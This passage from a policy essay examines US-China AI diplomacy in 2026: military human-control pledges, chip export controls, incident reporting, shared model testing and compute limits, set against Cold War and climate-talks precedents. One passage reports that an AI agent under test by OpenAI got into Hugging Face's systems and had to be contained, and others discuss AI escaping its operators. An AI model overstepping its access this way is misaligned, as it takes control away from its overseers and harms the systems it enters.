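- Bessent told CNBC the next day that the two leaders had agreed to keep humans involved "in any military decisions" that AI makes, and not to let it act autonomously in "major military actions".

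Only Bessent's version contains anything like a limit, and he described it in two ways. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he also said that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". This second rule is much weaker, because it would let a general order an attack and leave thousands of drones to choose their own targets, which a rule requiring humans to take part in every military decision would forbid.

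Even the stricter rule might not change much. Suppose software proposes 500 targets a day and an officer spends twenty seconds on each. The officer will have approved all of them in less than three hours, so a human will have taken part in every decision even though the software made most of them. Kitsch Liao, a China specialist at the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, makes a similar point in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. He thinks that unless governments define which decisions humans must make, commanders under pressure may come to rely on the machine's recommendations. Liao says the Chinese army wants AI so that it can decide faster than its enemies.

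VOA also notes that the military agreement does not appear in any written statement from the talks. According to *USA otrzymały wyraźne ostrzeżenie od Chin. Trump odpowiedział ws. Tajwanu* (2026), a report by the Polish radio station RMF24, the Chinese foreign ministry's summary did record that the leaders had discussed keeping AI under human control, but the White House had not yet issued its own summary. The nuclear declaration that Trump and Xi signed with Vladimir Putin the same day does not cover AI. An unwritten understanding can still restrain both sides, as the nuclear test moratorium of 1958 did, but in that case each side knew what the other had stopped doing.

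Neither military seems to be slowing down. At the end of September, the American defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of AI and drones (Frudd, 2026, *Bessent*, Epoch Times).

Trump was cautious about civilian rules. In his speech in Shenzhen he opposed "any form of globalist regulation", the same day Xi called for cooperation on AI safety. Trump later told reporters in Washington that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails", and told Fox News that both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", as long as these did not destroy "trillions of dollars of value". He did not name a rule that either country would adopt.

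### Did the quarrels stop anything?

The two governments quarrelled over AI and Taiwan throughout these months. RSIS (2024), a school of international studies in Singapore, argued in a commentary that AI talks could not be fully separated from the general state of relations. The talks continued through four serious quarrels in 2026.

The first dispute was over copying. *Beijing says China, US should work together to promote AI governance* (The Star, 2026) reports that before the May summit the White House had accused Chinese organisations of "industrial-scale" efforts to steal American technology, and Beijing had blocked the American company Meta from buying an AI agent developed by Chinese founders. *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms...* (The Next Web, September 2026) reports that on 8 September three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies of distillation,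 which means training their models on the outputs of American ones. At talks in July, Chinese officials had already defended distillation as a standard technique, according to *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...* (Reuters, November 2026). Washington wanted to discuss the accusation, among other things. The AI talks still took place less than two weeks after it was made, and Xi's visit also went ahead.

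Chip export controls are an older grievance. Since 2022 the United States has barred the sale of its most advanced AI chips to China, and China protested at Geneva. On 16 November 2026, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened the controls again, extending them to chips in overseas data centres, where Chinese companies can rent computing power. Xi still greeted Trump at the airport on 18 November and met him the next day.

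The talks have not loosened the controls either. Bessent said after the meeting that the most powerful chip China could buy, under licence, was still Nvidia's H200, and that China was ordering few. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, another American think tank, suggests that Trump is willing to talk to China about AI because he is confident that America is ahead. If so, Washington may find it fairly easy to hold talks while keeping its chip controls, whereas Beijing has to put up with the controls to keep the talks going.

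In November Jensen Huang resigned as chief executive of Nvidia. *The New York Times* had reported that he had an affair with a businesswoman whom American security services suspected of working for Chinese intelligence. China's foreign ministry called the spying allegation groundless, and Nvidia said its board had no reason to think national security or company secrets had been compromised. The affair could have given either government a reason to postpone the summit, especially since investigators were also looking into alleged smuggling of Nvidia's chips to China. Bessent said nobody raised it when Trump and Xi met.

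Taiwan is different, because the United States delayed arms sales to it while the AI talks went ahead. In September the Heritage Foundation (2026), a conservative American think tank, reported that a White House review was still holding up a package worth more than $14 billion. Trump had called such sales "a very good negotiating chip" with China. It is hard to tell whether Washington delayed the package to protect its talks with Beijing, and if it did, trade was probably a bigger reason than AI.

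Because of the delay, the dialogue has been tested less than it may seem. Beijing has broken off other talks with Washington because of disputes over Taiwan, and Xi repeated his warning about the island in Shenzhen. Nobody yet knows whether he would keep the AI channel open after a large arms sale to Taiwan. So far, rivalry has not prevented the two governments from talking about AI, but a promise to talk is easy to keep and can be broken with few consequences.

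The United States and China have not agreed to any limits on which AI models their companies may train, how much computing power they may use, or what tests they must run before release. The two countries' two understandings about human control concern military use of AI, and neither can be verified. The only measure in this record that holds back AI development is the American ban on selling advanced chips to China, which Washington imposed without China's agreement.

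## Can AI safety cooperation be separated from the competition over AI?

The United States and China could in principle compete freely over AI and still cooperate on its safety, meaning joint or reciprocal work to prevent accidents, misuse and loss of human control. Neither would have to accept a limit on how capable its systems may become. This would be compartmentalisation, which Johnson favoured for missile talks and Nixon rejected. But Johnson and Nixon were deciding whether to separate missile talks from the Vietnam War, whereas the United States and China would have to separate cooperation and competition over the same technology.

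### What neither side wants

According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), no state has an interest in a rival losing control of a superintelligence, an AI system that far outperforms people. Even an American who wants the United States to stay ahead has no reason to want a Chinese system to escape its operators, since it could damage American networks as easily as Chinese ones. The paper concludes that joint safety research might succeed even if other measures fail. Schelling reasoned similarly about a nuclear war that neither government had chosen.

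Xiao Qian, deputy director of a security studies centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, makes a similar case from the Chinese side in *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters* (2026). She worries that small groups could use AI to attack computer networks or misuse biology, and that a government will mistake a malfunction for an attack.

At least one AI accident has already involved both the United States and China. Xiao (2026) describes it in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*. An agent that OpenAI was testing got into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and a model from the Chinese company Z.ai helped to contain it.

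Researchers in the two countries also have more evidence in common than they did at the time of the Geneva talks. Singer (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* that Shanghai AI Lab now runs its own tests for extreme risks. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said the lab's results were similar to Anthropic's.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which came out of a meeting of scientists from several countries, compares AI developers to Boeing and Airbus, which compete for customers but share safety information. The comparison is useful but limited. Airlines and passengers can refuse to fly in an unsafe aircraft, and regulators can ground it, but nobody has that power over both American and Chinese AI.

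### A danger that is also a prize

In a September 2026 essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a global slowdown in AI development, which he said would require cooperation with China. He also urged Washington to keep restricting sales of advanced chips to China. The Los Angeles Times' *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China's AI development* (2026) reports that Trump played down the idea of a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI, wins", and that the Chinese state newspaper Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook".

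Competition is also one source of the danger. Domino Theory's *How Chip Export Controls Might Factor Into the U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue* describes an Anthropic policy memo arguing that if Chinese models catch up, companies in both countries will release products sooner and spend less time making them safe. Governments may then hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind.

Safety work can make it more tempting to cut corners in a race, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a country gains 100 by winning the race, loses 50 by losing it, and loses 1,000 in a catastrophe. If one country cuts corners, its chance of winning rises from 50 to 70 percent, which is worth 0.2 × 150, or 30. If cutting corners adds a 4 percent risk of catastrophe, the expected loss is 40, so neither country does it. Now suppose joint research halves that risk to 2 percent. The expected loss falls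 to 20, and both countries cut corners. Their chances of winning are even again, but together they have added a 4 percent risk of catastrophe. Safety research does not always have this effect, and with a smaller prize it would make everyone safer. But Schelling and Halperin accepted a similar risk when they admitted that less fear of total war might mean more small wars.

Some safety techniques also make AI more useful. Developers often train a model to give the kinds of answers that people rate highly. This makes the model less likely to produce harmful answers and better at other tasks, so a government that shares the technique also helps its rival compete.

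Private companies pose another problem. Xiao describes an "expertise-authority gap", in which companies and universities understand the risks but governments have the power to make policy. In 1972 the two governments owned the missiles they were limiting, but an American official who promises today to share a testing method may have to get it from a company that regards it as a trade secret.

An article on the website China-US Focus argues that Western governments expect rules and transparency to build trust gradually, while Chinese diplomacy more often treats trust as a condition for cooperation. The Chinese view is close to the stricter of Morgenthau's two conditions, that rivals must first stop fearing each other. But Beijing does not always require trust first, as the Lima statement showed.

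These objections are much stronger against some kinds of cooperation than others, and two studies from 2025 tried to work out which.

### Which research could rivals share?

Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, considered four risks of cooperating with a rival. The work could advance dangerous AI capabilities everywhere, help the rival more than oneself, expose secrets, or give the rival an opening for sabotage. The researchers then judged how far each risk applies to four areas of research:

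| Area | Advances AI everywhere | Helps the rival more | Exposes secrets | Allows sabotage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ways to verify claims about AI systems | Unlikely in most cases | Mostly avoidable | Possibly, about chips and data centres | Yes, through hidden flaws in the checking tools |
| Shared protocols, such as a definition of an AI incident | Very unlikely | Very unlikely | Little, if the topics are general | Not directly, though states may bend standards in their favour |
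| Shared infrastructure, such as computing power and software | Possible, if someone reuses it | Possible, but partners might notice | Possibly, about national systems | Yes, through misuse or tampering |
| Methods for testing models | Mostly indirect | Yes, by revealing how to get more out of a model | Yes, in fields such as cyberattack | Yes, if partners get access to the models |

Bucknall and colleagues concluded that verification research and protocols are easier areas for rivals to cooperate on. This is compatible with Coe and Vaynman's finding that most arms control fails at inspection, because designing an inspection tool with a rival is less dangerous than letting the rival inspect. American and Chinese engineers could develop a tool for measuring how much computing power a training run used, and test it on a machine that neither government cares about. Secrets would be at risk only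 when someone installed the tool in a working data centre. To guard against hidden flaws, Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such tools in public and paying people who find weaknesses.

The study is based on expert judgement, not experiments or surveys, and its authors deliberately did not assess how much good each kind of cooperation would do. This omission is important, since a topic can be safe to discuss precisely because little depends on it.

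### What the two countries' documents have in common

Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, looked for topics on which the two countries already hold similar views. They collected 44 documents, 30 Chinese and 14 American, including regulations, draft laws, company white papers and reports on new models. Bilingual researchers marked 430 passages and sorted them by the risk or policy each discussed. Two of them independently rated the overlap on each topic as strong, moderate or weak, and settled disagreements by discussion.

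The overlap was strong on two risks, unreliable systems and users not knowing how a system works. It was also strong on two policies, using AI to improve safety and consulting a range of experts and companies. It was moderate on dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone build a biological weapon, and weak on privacy, liability, risk assessment, disclosure of information and controls on inputs such as computing power.

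The two countries mostly agree on what makes a good product, but they differ more on security. In a 2023 order, the American government asked how much a model would add to what a would-be weapon maker could already do. A Chinese government-linked institute tested models for hazardous chemicals, but listed these chemicals with gambling and pornography as forbidden content. In 2024 a Chinese standards committee included chemical and biological weapons in a draft safety standard and removed them from a later one.

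The American half of the comparison is now dated. Of the 189 American passages, 161 came from the executive branch, many of them from the 2023 order, which Trump rescinded in January 2025. Siddiqui and colleagues acknowledge this. They also point out that agreement on a topic does not show that talks on it would help much.

Their first recommendation was that the two governments discuss tests for AI capabilities that matter to national security, and ways to keep powerful AI from terrorists and criminals. The 2026 talks covered keeping AI from terrorists and criminals, and Treasury Secretary Bessent promised an exchange on the tests. Official views have also moved closer. Xiao notes that Trump issued an order and a memorandum on AI security in June 2026, and that Xi devoted one of the four parts of his Shanghai speech that July to AI safety.

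Bucknall and colleagues put testing among the harder areas for cooperation, but researchers have since become more willing to discuss testing with rivals. The Singapore Consensus cites their study and lists "risk evaluations" among the areas of mutual interest. Singer, who co-wrote the study, now wants the two governments to begin with testing. Each side would learn most about the danger by cooperating on testing, so the benefits may justify the greater risk.

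### Five measures and their Cold War counterparts

Neither study examined the measures that governments might actually agree on. Five of them come up most often:

| Measure | Who gains more | What each side must reveal | Could the other side see a breach? | Closest Cold War agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting AI incidents | The side that gets the warning | That its own system failed, and how | Only if the damage reaches it | Nuclear accidents agreement, 1971 |
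| Human control of nuclear launch | The side less afraid of a surprise attack | Almost nothing | No | The same agreement's promise to maintain safeguards |
| Keeping dangerous capabilities from third parties | Probably the United States | How companies protect their models | Publication yes, theft often no | Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 |
| Sharing test methods | The side with weaker tests, probably China | How it tests, though not every result | Hardly, since either can hold back its best methods | Joint Verification Experiment, 1988 |
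| Limits on computing power or training | The United States under a freeze, China under an equal ceiling | What its data centres are doing | Large buildings yes, the work inside them no | Missile limits, 1972 |

### Reporting incidents

Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, report that the US and China discussed notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security at their September talks.

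Such incidents can be defined, though the two governments have yet to do so. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) sets out criteria for deciding which incidents governments should report abroad, and tests them on ten cases. Under these criteria, governments should report a network of more than 280 websites, linked to Russian military intelligence, that planted propaganda where AI companies would collect it as training data. When auditors tested ten major chatbots, they repeated the propaganda a third of the time. The criteria exclude the Israeli army's reported use of AI to identify targets, because it is military. Excluding military incidents is a sensible way to get an agreement, but it leaves out the kind of accident most likely to start a war.

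The propaganda case also suggests that governments cannot hide every incident. Intelligence analysts, journalists and independent auditors uncovered the network without any data from the AI systems.

A government will report more readily if doing so harms it less. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) describes the European Union's voluntary code for AI developers, under which a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. The code gives a company two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. Washington and Beijing could adopt similar terms. Xiao suggests starting with named emergency contacts in the relevant agencies.

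In 1971 Moscow and Washington promised to report nuclear mishaps, and each controlled the weapons and warning systems that might fail. AI incidents will often begin in a company, so both governments would need laws requiring companies to report to them first. A government could also attack a rival's network deliberately and use the reporting channel to call it an accident, a problem the superpowers hardly faced. Moscow could see for itself where Johnson's aircraft flew in 1967, but to check the claim, the victim of a cyberattack would need technical evidence such as the AI agent's logs, which might expose how the system works.

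### Humans and nuclear launch

Washington and Beijing already agree in principle that humans should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, a newsletter on Chinese AI policy, summarises proposals by Sun Chenghao, Xiao's colleague at Tsinghua, to build on this. He suggests that Britain, France and Russia join, and that governments agree on detailed "red lines" for software in nuclear command systems. He considers a complete ban on AI in those systems unrealistic.

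Bucknall and colleagues describe the Lima statement as an agreement to keep AI out of nuclear command and control altogether, but its wording does not go that far.

A promise never to automate nuclear launch looks even-handed, but a country that fears losing its leaders in a surprise attack gives up more by making it. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built Perimeter, a system that could send launch orders if its commanders were dead, although a few officers in a bunker still had to take part. China has far fewer warheads than the United States, so it has more reason to fear a surprise attack on its leaders.

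In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union promised to maintain safeguards against unauthorised nuclear launch. The promise worked without checks because each side wanted the safeguards anyway. Governments today also want to keep nuclear weapons under human control, but a government could install new software in its command system overnight without anyone abroad knowing, whereas a coded lock on a warhead stays in place once engineers fit it.

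### Keeping models from third parties

Terrorists with a powerful AI model would threaten both the United States and China, but the two countries differ in what they gain by sharing the technology. This makes the problem unlike the one behind the Non-Proliferation Treaty, since neither superpower wanted to give away bombs in the 1960s. Many Chinese companies publish the weights of their models, the numbers that make a model work, so that anyone can download and run them. Xi promotes this open approach to developing countries as a Chinese contribution. China would therefore lose some influence under a strict rule against spreading dangerous models, while the leading American companies already keep their weights mostly private. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University in Shanghai wants the dialogue to cover cyberattacks and loss of control, but warns against using AI security as a reason to restrict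 open-source models.

Inspectors under the Non-Proliferation Treaty could tell civilian fuel from weapons material, but the same AI model weights can help a student with chemistry homework and a terrorist with a nerve agent. If a company publishes the weights in breach of an agreement, everyone can see that it has done so, but nobody can take them back.

Cooperation against the theft of AI models is also hard to separate from competition. Siddiqui and colleagues find concern about theft in both American and Chinese documents, and Bucknall and colleagues think rivals could share general standards for protecting model weights without revealing their own defences. But American officials accuse Chinese companies of copying American models, and better protection against criminals would help American companies guard against Chinese ones.

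*How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* (MacCarthy 2026) argues that American officials now use export controls as an unofficial licensing system to decide which American models the public may use. Beijing too can order its companies to withhold a model. To cooperate on safety, each government would have to restrain its own companies, and a company that lost customers to a foreign competitor would have good reason to complain.

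*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) describes "Chips for Peace", a scheme Cullen O'Keefe proposed in 2024 that gives third countries a reason to join. Members would regulate advanced AI at home, share its benefits widely and withhold essential inputs such as chips from countries that stayed out. O'Keefe modelled his proposal on Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" programme. The scheme would suit a group that already included China much better than one that excluded China.

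### Comparing tests

Singer proposes that the two countries discuss how to organise "red teams", groups that deliberately try to make a model misbehave, but not share the prompts they use to extract sensitive data from models, or specialist knowledge in fields such as biology. He wants AI companies to help decide what can be shared, while the government stays alert to the companies' own interests.

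Safety cooperation is hard to separate from competition because a good safety test gets the most out of a model. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of telling a model to "think step by step", which testers used to find out what models could do and developers then built into their products. A test for a dangerous ability can also serve as a target for someone who wants to create that ability.

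From talks on AI safety, China would probably learn more about testing for national security risks, since its tests have concentrated on forbidden content, and the United States would learn more about China. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, quotes former American officials who value the talks for what they reveal about Beijing's advances and vulnerabilities. That is a good argument in Washington for holding the talks, but it also gives Beijing a reason to say little. Khrushchev's government had the same reason to refuse Eisenhower's Open Skies plan.

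The most encouraging precedent is the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988. American and Soviet scientists visited each other's test sites and measured the size of an underground nuclear explosion at each. Both countries had signed a treaty in 1974 that limited such tests to 150 kilotons, but neither had ratified it, partly because the United States doubted the measurements. The experiment helped them agree on measurement methods, and the treaty came into force in 1990.

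Two teams can measure the size of an explosion and compare results, but the abilities they find in a model depend on their skill as testers. Singer notes that models change after release, as developers update them and users discover new abilities. Learning to measure a rival's explosions also did not help anyone build a bigger bomb. The experiment took place while relations were improving quickly, so we can learn little from it about whether scientists could do the same in a worsening rivalry.

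### Limits on computing power

Training the most capable models takes thousands of specialised chips, which are easier to detect than ideas. A 2023 US executive order required companies to notify the government when they trained a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations. A limit on the number of calculations would go beyond safety cooperation in the narrow sense, since it would restrict how capable AI may become.

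The United States has more advanced chips than China, partly because of its own export controls. A freeze would preserve that lead, while an equal ceiling would remove it. Japan and the United States had the same quarrel over battleships in 1921. A technical formula will not settle the dispute over chips.

The nearest Cold War parallel is the 1972 freeze on missile launchers, after which the superpowers competed in warheads instead. *The Closing Window* (2026), which sets out a possible system of limits on AI training, warns that such thresholds could lose their effect in a similar way. If better methods halved the computing power needed for a given ability every year, then after three years a model trained within a fixed limit could match one that would originally have needed eight times as much.

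Unlike missile silos, chips have many civilian uses, and an observer outside a data centre cannot tell whether the chips inside are training a new model or answering customers' questions. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) lists verifying claims about another country's AI systems among the unsolved technical problems. Bucknall and colleagues add that devices for checking how companies use chips are at an early stage and would have to withstand tampering.

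Secret cheating could also bring a lasting advantage. The repeated game described earlier assumes that a cheater's rival can catch up, which brings the cheater's gain back down to 1 a year. If the cheater's new model gave it a lead worth 2.5 a year even after discovery, each side would have to give next year a weight of at least 0.8, up from 0.5. If the lead were worth 3 a year or more, no weight would be enough to sustain cooperation.

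*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models this problem for Plan A, a proposal by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. Under the plan, the United States and China would agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence. They would stop advancing AI in 2035, at the level of the best human experts, and resume in 2040, continuing safety research during the pause. In the model, each country is tempted to keep advancing AI secretly, and how long they cooperate depends largely on the cost of monitoring. If monitoring costs half the paper's baseline figure, cooperation is sustainable until month 31.8, a little over half the planned pause, but if it costs double the baseline, cooperation is not sustainable at all. The paper suggests that cheaper monitoring, faster responses to cheating and verified safety commitments could extend cooperation.

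Some researchers want to prepare for limits on AI before anyone agrees to them. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) proposes an "off switch", meaning the laws, institutions and equipment that would let governments halt dangerous AI work if they decided to. The paper comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that believes superintelligence would probably cause human extinction. A government could support building the off switch without promising to use it. But the preparations would include keeping track of chips, which would already reveal much of what a rival wants to know.

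*The Closing Window* suggests that the United States and China start smaller, by exchanging the locations of their major AI data centres. India and Pakistan exchange lists of their nuclear sites, but those lists support a promise not to attack the sites. Neither Washington nor Beijing has offered a similar promise about data centres, and without one, a list of them might look like a list of targets.

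### The oasis and the desert

The United States has tried before to keep a shared danger apart from its rivalry with China. John Kerry, whom President Joe Biden made his climate envoy in 2021, wanted the two countries to work on climate change regardless of their disputes over trade, Taiwan or human rights. His adviser Jonathan Pershing told American lawmakers that July that climate and human rights were things "we can separate out" (CNN, 2021). The talks had so far avoided reports, which Beijing denies, that solar panels were made with Uyghur forced labour in China.

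On 1 September 2021, Chinese foreign minister Wang Yi rejected Kerry's idea of separating climate cooperation from the rest of the relationship. He told Kerry that the Americans saw climate cooperation as an oasis, but that an oasis surrounded by desert would sooner or later become desert too. He also urged Washington to stop "containing and suppressing" China (CGTN 2021). According to the Asia Society, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman had already dismissed the separation.

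Even so, ten weeks later the two countries issued a joint climate declaration at a United Nations conference in Glasgow. Wang's warning came true the next summer. On 5 August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, Beijing suspended the climate talks along with several military and police contacts. In November Biden and Xi met in Bali and agreed to resume the climate talks. A year later the two governments promised that their next climate targets would cover all greenhouse gases, which was new for China.

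The climate precedent is therefore mixed evidence for compartmentalisation. The dispute over Taiwan interrupted the talks for only about three months, and they resumed even though neither Taiwan nor anything else in the dispute had been settled. A change of government in Washington later ended most of the cooperation. Trump ordered the United States out of the Paris climate agreement on his first day back in office in January 2025.

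Climate cooperation should have been easier to protect than AI cooperation, because neither country had to expose military secrets and each carried out its promises at home. A pause in talks also did little damage, since wind farms keep running without them. If a dispute over Taiwan closed an AI incident channel for three months, the two countries would lose it just when a malfunction was most likely to look like an attack. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, the Chinese defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. A method for testing models, by contrast, would still be useful if the talks that produced it stopped.

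### Chips for safety?

In 2021 Wang wanted something in return for continuing climate talks. In AI talks, the obvious thing for Beijing to ask for is chips, and Singer writes that the Chinese delegates at Geneva in 2024 already wanted Washington to lift its export controls.

Americans disagree over whether to bargain on this point. Singer thinks Washington should reject any trade of chips for safety promises, as it did in 2024. Chris McGuire, who worked on the controls under Biden, suspects Beijing sees the talks as a chance to win concessions, and he wants to pair the talks with tighter controls. Bessent believes the American lead makes the talks possible. He told CNBC in May, "I do not think we would be having the same discussions" if China were ahead.

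Paul Triolo, a consultant on technology policy, doubts that safety talks can survive a policy that publicly treats Chinese progress as theft. Sebastian Mallaby of the Council on Foreign Relations would consider loosening US export controls in exchange for a safety pact, since they have not stopped China from building powerful AI. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute asks what cooperation on advanced AI would even look like if Washington also denied China the computing power to develop it.

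A trade of chips for safety would be difficult to enforce. Once China had the chips, Washington could not take them back, but Beijing could break its safety promises at any time, perhaps without anyone noticing. Washington could refuse to sell the next generation of chips, and this would matter more as the old ones became obsolete. Even so, China's compliance would be harder to measure than the advantage Washington had given up.

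Chinese officials have linked safety cooperation to the competition over AI. In an interview after the September summit, reported in ChinaTechNews' *China warns US against creating ‘iron curtain’ around AI* (2026), Ambassador Xie Feng asked Washington not to draw an "iron curtain" around AI and called for joint "guardrails and brakes". Xi has made the link more directly. According to a column in the Jewish World Review, he said in a July speech that AI must always remain under human control, and also opposed "overstretching the national security concept", Beijing's usual complaint about export controls. The column adds that a social media account affiliated with Chinese state television warned that safety talks might become another way to contain China. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) also lists export controls and "technological blockades" among the obstacles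 to cooperation, although it describes the shared risks as a basis for agreement.

Chinese scholars tend to stop short of asking for an end to the controls. Cai wants reciprocity and says China would not accept being "folded passively" into rules that the United States had written alone. Xiao thinks the main obstacles are political rather than technical, and asks both governments to avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions just before a dialogue. She also criticises Beijing for not publishing its own agenda.

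Washington tightened its chip controls three days before the Shenzhen meeting, against Xiao's advice. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, according to NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*, but the Chinese account of the meeting still promised more cooperation on AI. Beijing kept chip controls and AI cooperation separate, at least that week. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist quoted in the same report, thinks Beijing sees Trump as its best hope of stopping further controls, because other members of his administration are pushing for them. If she is right, Beijing is protecting its relationship with Trump more than its cooperation on AI, and it might act differently under another president.
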